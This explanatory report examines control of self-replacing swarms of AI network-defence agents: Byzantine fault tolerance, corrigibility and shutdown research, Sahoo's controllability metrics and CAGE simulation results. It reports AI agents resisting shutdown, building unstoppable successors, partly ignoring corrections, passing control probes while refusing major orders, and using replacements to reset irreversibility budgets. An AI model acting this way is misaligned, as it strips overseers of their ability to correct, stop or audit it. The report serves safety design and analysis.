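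Reserving time for early recoveries may delay the removal of a quiet intruder. In the nine-member example, it lengthens the cycle from 90 to 270 minutes. The attacker who needs an hour per member could then hold five members, provided none attracted suspicion. Restoring two members at a time would shorten the cycle to 120 minutes but would require eleven members.

### When every replacement is the same

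The bounds are useful only if members fail more or less independently. Castro and Liskov warn that if failures are strongly correlated, a replicated group may be no safer than a single machine. Suppose each of nine members has a 1 percent chance of being compromised during one window. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more are compromised in the same window is about 1 in 12,500. If the members are identical and one attack works on all of them, the chance is 1 in 100, the same as for a single agent.

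The timing argument also fails if replacements are identical. The attacker in the example may need 60 minutes to compromise the first member, but repeating a working attack on an identical copy may take seconds, and the attacker can reuse it after each recovery. Common-mode failures like this can also happen without an attacker, as when a defective CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers in July 2024.

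The usual remedy is to make members differ internally but behave the same outwardly. Castro and Liskov suggest different operating systems, independently written versions of the service, and different administrators and locations. For each recovery, the firewall built by Sousa, Bessani and colleagues picked a random disk image from a pool with different passwords and system versions. In *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System*, Platania, Obenshain and colleagues (2014) went further and used a compiler that rearranges the program's internal layout after every recovery. An attack that works on one copy because it relies on where code sits in memory should then fail on the next.

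According to Platania and colleagues, this variety forces an attacker to develop f + 1 different attacks. For the group of nine, that means three attacks instead of one, only a modest obstacle for a well-funded opponent with years to prepare. The benefit is greater when recovery also replaces each version with a new one, because attacks prepared in advance may no longer work. The researchers calculate that such a system could have a 95 percent chance of remaining correct for 30 years. The result depends on the chance that a single replica goes a year without being compromised, which administrators can only estimate from sources such as bug reports and security alerts.

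Rearranging the code doesn't change what it does, so a flaw in the protocol itself survives in every version, as Platania and colleagues acknowledge. Independent programming teams can remove some of these flaws but not all. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post on an earlier paper by Castro and Liskov, notes that developers tend to make similar mistakes on the same difficult points. Defensive agents that learn have a further problem, because nine differently compiled agents that use the same trained network will misread the same log entry in the same way.

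### A recovery component outside the members' control

A compromised agent that controls its own recovery can postpone it, for example by slowing its clock so that a recovery due after 90 minutes starts much later. In their 2006 report, Sousa and colleagues prove a more general result about systems that have no guaranteed limits on processing and message delays. If an attacker can bring down more than f members within some finite time, such a system can't guarantee that it will finish its work or restore its members first. This matters more for attacks than for accidents, which happen more or less at random, because an attacker can create the delays deliberately.

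They therefore divide the system into two parts. The ordinary part does the work and may run late or be compromised. A separate recovery component on each machine has a reliable clock and, where recoveries need coordination, a private network to the others. The recovery component may be tamper-proof hardware or a protected software layer beneath the operating system. In Platania and colleagues' physical version, a separate computer on an isolated network switches each server's power off and on, which a compromised server can't prevent.

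People could control regeneration through this component. Castro and Liskov considered involving administrators in recovery but rejected the idea as impractical at the frequency they wanted. The nine-member group would need 144 approvals a day, and whoever gave them would soon stop checking each one. People could instead decide in advance which clean copy the component installs, how many members the group may have and which keys they may hold, and let recoveries run on a timer. Platania and colleagues already have administrators periodically replace the read-only copy of the operating system with a patched version. Castro and Liskov's system can alert an administrator when a recovery takes too long, and administrators can take over if the protective hardware fails. Because the component is local, recovery would continue under the rules people had set even if an enemy cut the outside link.

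The Byzantine bounds assume a fixed list of members. In Castro and Liskov's design, each machine keeps the others' public keys in protected memory. A replacement takes over an existing member's place, so the group does not grow. An agent that can copy itself to a new host and give the copy a vote violates this assumption. Two compromised members out of nine are within the limit, but if each adds one hostile copy, the group has four hostile members out of eleven, which is more than a third. A self-replicating swarm can therefore rely on the bounds only if something other than its members decides who gets a vote.

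The component is also an obvious target. The guarantees assume that its parts may crash but nobody can corrupt them, and the prototypes didn't fully meet this condition. In Sousa, Bessani and colleagues' firewall, the trusted part ran on ordinary Linux without strict timing guarantees, and its control network shared a physical switch with the network the firewall protected. Platania and colleagues warn that in the virtual-machine version, an attacker who takes over the underlying control software could reach the recovery scheduler.

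Honest mistakes are dangerous too. If people approve a faulty copy, the group of nine will have three faulty members after 30 minutes and nine after 90. Restoring members one at a time at least gives operators a chance to stop after the first or second.

### How shared knowledge can defeat replacement

In Platania and colleagues' system, a restored member checks its stored data against its peers' and needs f + 1 matching answers, which would be three in the group of nine. This protects it against one or two corrupted peers, but not against a mistake that the healthy members have also adopted, such as the rule against the nightly backup.

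Large stores of knowledge also slow recovery. In Platania and colleagues' group of four replicas, transferring one gigabyte of data took 36 seconds, and transferring a terabyte took almost ten hours.

Guo, McDirmid and colleagues, in *Failure Recovery*, warn that recovery in cloud services can copy a small failure from machine to machine until the whole service goes down. A simple contagion model shows when something similar could happen in a swarm. The rates below are invented for illustration and don't come from any real swarm, although researchers have measured contagion among language-model agents. Let x be the share of members that hold a harmful rule:

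dx/dt = 0.3x(1 − x) − 0.5x

The first term is the spread. While nearly all members are clean, each contaminated one passes the rule to 0.3 others an hour. The second term is replacement at a rate of 0.5 an hour, so a contaminated member lasts two hours on average and contaminates 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 others in that time. Because this number is below 1, contamination dies out.

If half of the replacements pick up the rule again from the shared store, the effective removal rate falls to 0.25 an hour. An infected position in the group then stays infected for four hours on average, counting the replacements that inherit the rule, and the ratio rises to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The contamination now persists, doubling about every 14 hours at first and levelling off at a sixth of the group.

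With these rates, the turning point comes when 40 percent of replacements are recontaminated. Faster replacement can help, and doubling the rate would bring the ratio back to 0.6. But if every replacement picks up the rule, no replacement rate is high enough.

Scheduled recovery can make the problem worse because it also restarts healthy members, which can pick up the harmful rule when they restart. If the system restarts them at the same rate and half of them also come back with the rule, about 64 percent of the group ends up contaminated.

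The model assumes that all members are equally likely to contaminate one another and that the store stays contaminated at a constant level. A real swarm would be less regular, and its operators might notice the rule and withdraw it. But they should still remove the rule from the shared store, or cut replacements off from the store, before replacing members.

### What a vote cannot settle

Byzantine agreement ensures that healthy members reach the same decision, which may still be bad. Lamport and colleagues also want to prevent a few traitors from causing the generals to adopt a bad plan, but they decline to define a bad plan. They observe that under majority voting, a few traitors can change the outcome only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. This is reasonable for generals choosing between attack and retreat, but not for cyber-defence.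 If healthy agents are evenly divided over whether to wipe the booking server, wiping it is a bad decision, because nobody can undo it and waiting might settle the question.

A unanimous vote can also be wrong. Nine uncompromised agents with the same faulty detector will agree to block the backup. Castro and Liskov guarantee that the group behaves like a single correct computer that carries out requests one at a time. Such a computer would also carry out a destructive request made with a stolen administrator password. A unanimous vote also can't give the network's owner a legal right to interfere with another company's server.

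The theorems also fit some parts of a swarm better than others. Castro and Liskov's method requires members to start from the same data and produce the same result from the same request. It therefore suits a list of members, a store of approved rules, a log of directives, or a firewall whose machines all inspect the same traffic. It suits language-model agents poorly because their answers vary from run to run. It also helps little when members see different things. If only the agent on the booking server can see the server's processes, its eight peers have no independent evidence to vote on, so even a unanimous vote is no more reliable than that agent's report.

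## How correction and shutdown could survive learning and replacement

A vote among the agents can't correct a mistake they all share, so people need a way to change or stop the whole group. The correction also has to last as the agents learn and new ones replace old ones. Researchers have worked on parts of this problem for more than a decade, mostly for a single idealised agent.

### Correction that carries over to successors

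*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, and sets four minimum conditions. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or switch it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the breakage. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems, so it may create another agent only if that agent is corrigible too.

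The condition on successors matters most in a swarm that replaces lost members. Suppose an operator forbids all agents from deleting files, and the agent on the booking server later installs a replacement for a lost agent on the mail server. The replacement would have to be given the ban and accept the operator's stop orders. It would also have to pass both requirements on to any agent it creates. The operator would need to know that the replacement exists.

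Soares and colleagues assume that the agent creates its own successor. If a separate controller creates it instead, correction can fail even when no agent resists, because the controller may mistake a stopped agent for a lost one and install a new copy. A stop order therefore has to reach whatever replaces lost agents, as a standing instruction not to replace the stopped one.

Some agents might also resist shutdown. Soares and colleagues point out that a simple program will stop on command if its programmers write it that way. Shutdown is harder to ensure when an agent can consider disabling the stop code or building successors without it. Scripted defensive agents can't do this, but agents built on language models might, and some models have resisted shutdown in experiments.

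An agent that maximises a numerical score, called a utility function, usually scores less if someone shuts it down. Its designers could add a reward for shutting down, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. If a defensive agent expects 100 points from a day's work and 50 from shutdown, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the shutdown button, but raising the shutdown reward to 150 gives it a reason to break something so that they will press it.

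Soares and colleagues therefore examine *utility indifference*, which adjusts the shutdown reward so that the agent expects the same total either way. The adjustment for an action *a* is:

f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed, a] − E[U_S | button pressed, a]

U_N measures how well the agent does its normal work, U_S measures how well it shuts down, and E is the expected value. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus the adjustment.

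This removes the simplest reasons to prevent or provoke a shutdown, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to keep its successors stoppable. Suppose an agent expects 100 points from normal work if it installs a replacement that nobody can stop. Connecting the replacement to the stop system takes a few seconds and lowers this to 99.9 points. If someone presses the button, U_S is 0 for the unstoppable replacement and 50 for the stoppable one, so the adjustment adds 100 points for the first and 49.9 for the second. The agent therefore expects 100 points against 99.9 whether or not anyone presses the button, and it installs the unstoppable replacement. Raising the penalty for unstoppable successors doesn't help because the adjustment cancels it. Soares and colleagues prove that an indifferent agent won't give up any normal work, however little, to keep its successors stoppable.

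Indifference can also give the agent a reason to shut itself down. In one example, an agent receives 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin scores 5 points on average. The agent could build a device that presses its own shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so normal work scores 10 points, and the indifference adjustment gives the agent the same score for shutting down. Building the device therefore raises its expected score from 5 to 10. By the same logic, a defensive agent might arrange to go offline whenever an intruder gets in.

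Designers also cannot require an agent to keep its successors stoppable above all else. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might use its resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. They concluded in 2015 that nobody had a solution.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a reward scheme designed to remove an agent's incentive to resist correction. The agent may refuse any correction without penalty, so it gains nothing by sabotaging the correction channel. Its reward for an action is the value the action would have had if the agent had refused corrections, plus a small bonus if it actually accepts them. Suppose that, with refusal allowed, going straight to work is worth 10 points and disabling the channel first is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight to work and accepting corrections earns 10.1, the highest score available.

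Hudson extends the method to agents that create other agents, and reports that it worked in small simulated grid worlds and, through prompts, in language models. But Hudson notes that the method doesn't discourage an agent from preventing correction when it loses nothing by doing so. An agent may lose nothing by installing a replacement from an old copy with an outdated stop key, so the designers would have to make this disadvantageous to the agent or impossible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also criticises indifference for not ensuring that successors inherit corrigibility, and claims that its proposed set of values would do so even when agents replicate themselves.

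It is also unclear what stopping should mean. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent running heavy machinery should halt it at once if doing so would endanger people nearby. A defensive agent that stops halfway through a repair may leave the booking server isolated, with no program left to reconnect it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for different shutdown behaviour in different circumstances, but leaves successors aside. For a swarm, people would have to decide beforehand which blocks a stopping agent removes and which it leaves in place.

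### When an agent has reason to ask

Another approach is to give the agent a reason to seek human judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models an agent that is trying to benefit a person but isn't sure what would help. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose a defensive agent plans to isolate the booking server because it calculates an 80 percent chance that someone is stealing data. Isolation scores 10 points if the theft is real and loses 20 if the traffic is only a backup.

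| Agent's choice | Theft (80%) | Backup (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Ask an analyst who is always right | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent does best by asking, because the analyst stops it only when isolation would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks its plan could turn out either well or badly.

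The advantage of asking shrinks if the analyst makes mistakes. If the analyst is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases of each kind, asking is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is less than acting at once when *e* exceeds a third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

Higher confidence also weakens an agent's reason to consult an analyst. If the agent is 99 percent sure of the theft, isolating at once is worth 9.7 points and asking a perfect analyst is worth 9.9. Asking is then the worse choice if the analyst errs in more than about 2 percent of cases. Sharing knowledge could make agents overconfident. If eight peers confirm a theft because they all use the same faulty rule, an agent that treats their reports as independent evidence will become nearly certain and have little reason to consult anyone.

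The model also assumes that the person is the agent's only source of information about whether the plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. In a swarm, reports from peers are another source. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and criticises the original's statistical assumptions as typically unrealistic. Hudson objects, more fundamentally, that the result applies only to an agent that already tries to do what people want, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

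In the game, the agent can ask without penalty and always gets an answer. But on a network under attack, the link may be down. If the agent must do nothing when it gets no answer, and the probability of an answer is *q*, then asking a perfect analyst is worth 8q. When *q* is below one half, the agent does better by not asking. Letting it act when no answer comes, as Blue-17 did, would restore its reason to ask but also bring back the problem of jamming.

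Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that unnecessary doubt makes an agent less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, which may be a thousand for a defensive agent. Designers therefore can't keep agents open to correction and shutdown by making them doubt everything.

Someone who orders a shutdown could be an intruder using a stolen password. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. It describes designing agents that defer to the right people and still refuse misuse as an unsolved problem. Defensive agents need as much proof of origin for stop orders as for deletion orders.

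### Interrupting a group that learns

Operators may interrupt defensive agents often, for maintenance as well as for mistakes, and agents that are still learning may draw the wrong lesson. Orseau and Armstrong illustrated this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) with a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, people shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it may learn to stay inside, although nobody wanted it to.

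They call an agent *safely interruptible* if it learns to act as though no one would ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods have this property already. Many agents store an estimate, Q, of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After every step they move the estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus a discounted value for what comes next. The two standard methods differ in how they set that value:

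- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next situation.
- Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

If an operator freezes the agent, Sarsa includes the value of being frozen in its estimate, while Q-learning still uses the value of the best action the agent could have taken. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

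One of those conditions is that the agent must keep exploring. Constant interruption would prevent this, so the stop button must sometimes fail during learning, though the chance that it works rises towards certainty over time. In one proposed schedule, with its constant at the highest permitted value, about one press in seven fails after 1,000 steps and one in fourteen after a million. A smaller constant reduces the failures but slows exploration under heavy interruption. On a live network, operators should probably accept slower or biased learning rather than a stop button that may not work.

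In a group, agents also learn from interruptions to their peers. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, riding in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a crash. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car, though never interrupted itself, learns to keep Adam from braking by following too closely.

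A simpler game in their proof shows how this distortion arises. Two agents each score 1 when they choose the same option. Suppose agents A and B each send traffic through one of two inspection points, and B chooses point 1 in 90 percent of rounds. A then averages 0.9 by choosing point 1 and 0.1 by choosing point 2. If an operator doing maintenance forces B onto point 2 in half of all rounds, A's averages become 0.45 for point 1 and 0.55 for point 2, so A switches to point 2. When the maintenance ends, A's choice will match B's in only a tenth of rounds until one of them relearns.

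El Mhamdi and colleagues offer two remedies. If each agent sees what all the others did and keeps a separate estimate for every combination of actions, interruptions don't distort what it learns. But nine agents with ten actions each have a billion combinations. Agents that track only their own actions can instead discard every round in which any agent was interrupted. In the example, this returns A's averages to 0.9 and 0.1.

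The proof for discarding rounds depends on several conditions:

- After each step, every agent receives a correct signal of whether anyone was interrupted.
- Every agent can observe the state of the whole system.
- The system has a finite number of states and actions, and can get from any state to any other.
- Agents store their estimates in lookup tables, not neural networks.
- Agents go on trying every action in every state.

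Real networks satisfy few of these conditions. No agent sees a whole network, modern defenders use neural networks, and operators don't want an agent to keep experimenting with destructive actions such as disk wipes. A compromised member could also falsely report an interruption to make its peers discard good experience. El Mhamdi and colleagues consider their definition suited to agents that don't communicate, but members of a swarm that shares knowledge could learn a distorted lesson from a peer even after discarding their own interrupted rounds. A replacement that starts with a policy trained on such lessons would inherit the distortion.

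Discarding experience can also cause errors, as Orseau and Armstrong warned. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that an interruption doesn't depend on how the round turns out. If operators label a round as interrupted only after isolation has caused an outage, the remaining records will contain no such outages, and the agents will learn that isolation is always safe.

The method also becomes wasteful in large groups. If operators interrupt each of 100 agents independently in 1 percent of rounds, at least one interruption occurs in 63 percent of rounds, and all 100 agents must discard those rounds.

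Safe interruptibility also conflicts with the reasoning in the off-switch game, where the agent treats a press of the button as evidence that its plan was bad. A safely interruptible agent learns nothing from the press. That makes sense if the operator is installing an update, but not if the agent was about to block the backup again. An operator who stops an agent for a mistake still has to correct the mistake separately.

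### Measuring control while the swarm is running

The work described so far is about designing agents that accept correction. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) covers how commanders could tell whether agents in the field still accept it. Its framework for military AI agents lists six ways of losing control, each with a measure converted to a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means full control.

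| Failure | What happens | Value between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the operator | n₁ = 1 − average distance between intended and actual meaning |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does | n₂ = Correction Impact Ratio ÷ target, at most 1 |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgement | n₃ = 1 − largest gap in confidence ÷ maximum gap |
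| Commitment irreversibility | Minor authorised actions add up to something nobody can undo | n₄ = 1 − irreversibility spent ÷ budget |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | n₅ = 1 − time since last checkpoint ÷ maximum time |
| Cascade severance | Members' reactions to each other cut the group off from control | n₆ = Swarm Coherence Score |

The Correction Impact Ratio compares what a correction did with what it was meant to do:

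CIR = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change in behaviour

If an operator tells an agent to cut its blocking by half and the agent cuts it by a tenth, the ratio of actual to requested change is 0.2. Sahoo would require a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones.

The irreversibility budget scores every action from 0 (people can fully undo it) to 1 (they can't undo it at all). When the running total reaches the budget, the agent must pause until a person authorises more. In network defence, a temporary block might score close to 0 and a disk wipe close to 1. A second budget covers the whole group.

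Cascade severance is the failure most specific to swarms. When one compromised agent behaves oddly, its peers become more defensive and resist corrections. This makes them look suspicious too, so the reaction spreads until nobody can direct the swarm, even though each agent responded sensibly to what it saw. Blue-17 overwrote a peer after one invalid signature, which could start this reaction. Sahoo would have agents report a suspicious peer to the operator and let only the operator or an authorised coordinating agent raise defences. This slows the response to a real compromise, particularly if the operator is out of reach.

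The Swarm Coherence Score is the share of members that respond correctly to the latest test order and act consistently with their last confirmed instructions:

SCS = responsive and consistent members ÷ all members

Sahoo calls the test orders *control probes*. They are small, harmless corrections that should look like routine commands, so that an agent can't obey only the tests. But an agent under an attacker's control could still pass every probe by obeying every minor order and refusing only the major ones.

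The overall Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six values:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

The score is the lowest of the six measures, so good results on five can't hide a failure on the sixth. The score determines how much the agents may do.

| Score | Level | What agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Continue, with more checkpoints and probes |
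| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Take reversible actions only, with budgets frozen |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Protect themselves and hold position; anything else needs explicit approval |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Carry out a preset safe behaviour and nothing else |

A system outside the agents enforces these limits, so an agent can't argue its way around them. If the Swarm Coherence Score falls too low, this system uses probes to find unresponsive members and cuts them off from the others. The responsive members form a smaller group, and operators try to recover or deactivate the rest, starting with the most dangerous.

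### Eight drones over a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a contested river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data suggesting a valuable target, and three drones accept it. The gap between their assessment and the commander's lowers the score to 0.64, so the commander orders more checkpoints and sends a probe to the three drones.

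Five minutes later, the commander tells all the drones to ignore the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere, which gives it a Correction Impact Ratio of 0.4. The score falls to 0.58, which limits the drones to reversible actions. At 33 minutes, the commander resets the third drone's disputed beliefs to neutral and has it rebuild them from verified sources, and an audit flags the false data feed for the whole group. The score rises to 0.71, then to 0.86 after a checkpoint at 45 minutes.

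The example makes the framework easy to follow, but its numbers raise some doubts. The drone disregarded 60 percent of a direct order, yet this alone would have led only to closer monitoring. Sahoo uses a target of 0.6 to convert the drone's ratio of 0.4 to a value of 0.67. The score fell to 0.58, which triggered the restrictions, only because the belief gap was worse. Elsewhere in the example, his figures imply a target of 1, which would have given the drone a value of 0.4.

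The recovery isn't quite consistent either. At 33 minutes, the lowest value was the remaining irreversibility budget, at 0.71. The amount used can't fall on its own, so this value could reach 0.86 only if someone more than doubled the total budget or reset the count, and the example mentions neither.

In the example, the cascade never happens, and the Swarm Coherence Score stays at 1.0 throughout, even while one drone fails to follow its instructions. By Sahoo's definition, the score should have dropped to seven eighths. The example therefore does not show how well isolating and reforming a group would work.

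### Budgets that a replacement could reset

In the example, each of the eight drones has an irreversibility budget of 5, and the group has a budget of 25. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the group can reach its limit while every member is still within its own. If all the drones use their budgets equally, the group reaches its limit when each has used 3.125. The group budget exists because many small actions by different members can do as much lasting damage as a few large ones by a single agent.

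Taken literally, the response levels would restrict an agent even earlier. An agent that has spent more than 2 of its 5 points has a remaining-budget value below 0.6, which puts it under restricted autonomy and freezes its budget. Eight agents at that point would have spent only 16 points in total, so neither limit would ever be reached unless a commander lifted the freeze. Yet the dashboard doesn't warn about a low budget until the value falls below 0.3. Sahoo acknowledges that his measures still need calibrating against real data.

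He doesn't discuss replacement members, which create a loophole. If a new agent starts with a full budget, each replacement resets the spending limit. In the nine-member group described earlier, which restores every member every 90 minutes, each place in the group would get 16 new budgets a day. With a limit of 5 points per agent, the agents filling one place could together spend 80 points a day. This could happen unintentionally, but an attacker who can make agents crash could also exploit it.

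The group budget may not close the loophole. Sahoo calculates the group's total by adding up the points its members have used, but doesn't specify whether lost members still count. If they don't, losing a drone that has used 5 points frees 5 points for the others. It would be safer to count every action permanently against the group's budget. An individual limit can still work if a replacement inherits what remains of its predecessor's budget and agents that copy themselves must divide the remainder among the copies. In either case, something outside the agents should keep the count, because a compromised agent could report that it had used nothing.

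Replacements can also distort the Swarm Coherence Score. Suppose three members of a group of ten stop responding, which lowers the score to 0.7, and a controller installs three new ones. If the controller drops the lost members from the count, the score returns to 1.0, even though three agents that may be hostile are still running. If it still counts them, the score is 10 out of 13, or 0.77. Operators should count an agent until they have confirmed that it has stopped.

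The thresholds also allow many members of a large swarm to fail before the dashboard gives a warning. In a swarm of 100, the warning comes only when 31 members have stopped responding properly. That leaves almost no margin, because Byzantine agreement in a swarm of that size tolerates at most 33 traitors.

### Triggering the restrictions on purpose

An enemy can also use the safeguards against the defenders. If the maximum time between checkpoints is an hour, jamming the link for just over 24 minutes lowers the score enough to restrict the agents, and jamming it for more than 48 minutes puts them in the safe state. A drone in that state may fly home, but a defensive agent that powered down would leave its server unprotected when an intruder is already targeting it.

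Sahoo anticipates this and calls it *denial-of-governance*. Besides interfering with the measures directly, an enemy could fake evidence that a good data source is corrupt, which would lead commanders to erase accurate beliefs. It could also make healthy agents look suspicious so the system isolates them. He proposes varying the thresholds randomly within approved ranges, keeping their exact values secret and including such attacks in tests. Secrecy and randomness would help against an enemy trying to push the score just below a threshold, but not against one who jams the link. They would also make it harder for operators to predict what their own agents will do.

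Sahoo also recognises that the framework could overload operators and suggests studying the use of AI for routine monitoring. That would reduce their workload, but they would then rely on another automated system to know whether they were still in control.

### Binding the replacements

A designer could keep replacement agents under existing directives in three main ways. Parts of each appear in published proposals, but applying them to replacements is this report's untested inference.

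| Method | Published basis | What happens when communications fail |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements inherit signed directives | Orseau and Armstrong allow a digitally signed message to trigger an interruption | Agents keep working, but under orders that may be out of date |
| Permissions expire unless someone renews them | Sahoo limits agents to reversible actions after a missed checkpoint | Agents gradually lose their strongest powers |
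| Only an outside controller can create agents | Castro and Liskov's recovery hardware, and later designs like it | A remote controller can't replace losses; a local one can refill only existing places |

*Signed directives* would let a new agent check that an authorised person issued its orders, even if an untrustworthy peer passed them on. But a signature doesn't prove that an order is still in force. An intruder could give the new agent last month's list of orders, which has a valid signature but lacks yesterday's ban on deleting files. Numbering the lists helps the agent reject older ones if it, or the machine it runs on, stores the highest number it has seen. In an isolated part of the network, the latest list available may still be out of date. The method also depends on people keeping the signing key safe and on agents continuing to check signatures.

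*Expiring permissions* work even if an order to stop never arrives. If permission to wipe disks lasts an hour, an agent that no one can reach loses it within the hour. A shorter period limits the damage a lost agent can do, but also lets an attacker who jams communications disarm a healthy one sooner. Letting only the dangerous permissions expire would make sense, because an isolated agent could then still watch, raise alarms and block traffic temporarily. The check for whether a permission has expired has to run outside the agent, like the timer for scheduled recovery.

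*Creation by an outside controller* best prevents agents from gaining extra votes and fresh budgets by multiplying. A protected recovery component on each machine, like those described earlier, keeps working when the link is down. But it can't extend the defence to a new machine, which is a loss if the attack spreads to one that has no agent.

The methods cover different weaknesses, so a designer would probably combine them. The protected component on each machine could hold the latest signed directives, any order to leave the machine without an agent, and the record of irreversible actions. It would give these to each replacement before the replacement could act. The group's total use of points is harder to track when the network splits, because agents in one part can't see how many points the others have used. Operators could divide the budget in advance, giving each of five network segments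 5 of the 25 points. The group would then stay within its limit, but a segment under heavy attack could run out while the other four still had 20 unused points between them.

None of this stops a compromised agent from copying itself to a machine that has no protected component. The copy wouldn't check any directives or keep count of what it used. Other machines could still reject its commands if they accepted commands only from agents on the controller's list. However, a machine with an outdated list would also reject a legitimate new agent sent to help it.

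## Simulation experiments with trained network defenders

A defender that learns by trial and error can't practise on a live network, because its early mistakes would cut off real users. Researchers therefore train defenders in simulated networks. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) point out that almost all the evidence for learned defence comes from simulators and small test beds. They know of no defender in production use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

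### How a defender learns

At each step of a simulation, the defender receives an observation, such as the latest alerts from the booking server, and chooses an action, such as isolating that server. The simulator works out what the attacker and ordinary users do next, then gives the defender a numerical reward. Over many practice runs, called episodes, the training program adjusts the defender's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the total reward. Most rewards in network defence are penalties, so the best possible total is usually zero.

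Many researchers use a simulator called CybORG, which is also used for a series of public contests called the CAGE challenges. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), entrants in the first two contests trained one defender for a small company network, and in the third they trained several to protect a network of drones. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the results of an early winner. The defender lost 10 points for each step an intruder was on the operational server, but its average loss against two active attackers was only 2.66 to 8.09 points in episodes of 30 to 100 steps, so the intruder can't usually have held the server for long.

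The defender could be trained for both attackers, however, because they followed fixed strategies. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes how the first contest's winners trained one policy against each attacker and a third to choose between the two, a simple form of hierarchical learning. This prepares a defender for familiar opponents, but perhaps not for others. BAE Systems later trained new attackers against the second contest's winning defender and found it highly exploitable, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, which covers a British defence research programme.

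### Five defenders in one network

CAGE Challenge 4 is closer to a swarm, with five defenders that each protect one part of a larger network. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) puts language-model agents in this setting and describes its layout. Two deployed military networks each have a restricted and an operational zone. A headquarters network has public, administrative and office zones, and the attacker starts in a contractor's network. Simulated users work throughout and occasionally let the attacker in by falling for a phishing message.

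Each episode has a planning phase and two mission phases, with different limits on communication between zones. Some operational zones are isolated during active missions, much as jamming might isolate part of a real swarm. The network also changes between episodes, so a defender can't simply memorise a layout. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports a range of one to six servers and three to ten user machines in each subnetwork.

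An episode lasts 500 steps. Analysing a machine takes two steps, removing an intruder's program takes three, and restoring the machine from a clean image takes five. The team loses points when users can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker does damage. It loses another point each time it orders a machine restored, although the contest's published reward tables omit this penalty.

The usual baselines are two defenders with published code, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP represents the network as a graph of connected machines, while H-MARL Expert, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses hierarchical learning. Rice and colleagues reran both and also tested them against an attacker that focuses on causing damage.

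| Defender | Published score | Score when repeated | Score against the damage-focused attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −1,115.65 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −842.76 |

The new attacker could take the same actions as the old one, but took control of machines faster and returned more often to those it already held. These changes alone made both defenders lose about six times as many points. A good score in the contest is therefore weak evidence of how a defender would cope with an opponent that behaves differently.

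Small differences in score mean little, because the uncertainty interval around each repeated score is about 20 points wide and only 4.65 points separated the first two entries in the contest. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that the best learned defender without hand-written rules finished fifth.

H-MARL Expert's lead over KEEP is larger, at about 51 points, but about 40 of those points come from the one-point penalty for each order to restore a machine. H-MARL Expert gave about 40 fewer of these orders per episode. This is an advantage if restoring a machine interrupts someone's work, but it doesn't show that H-MARL Expert is better at finding intruders.

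### Orders that never reached the defenders

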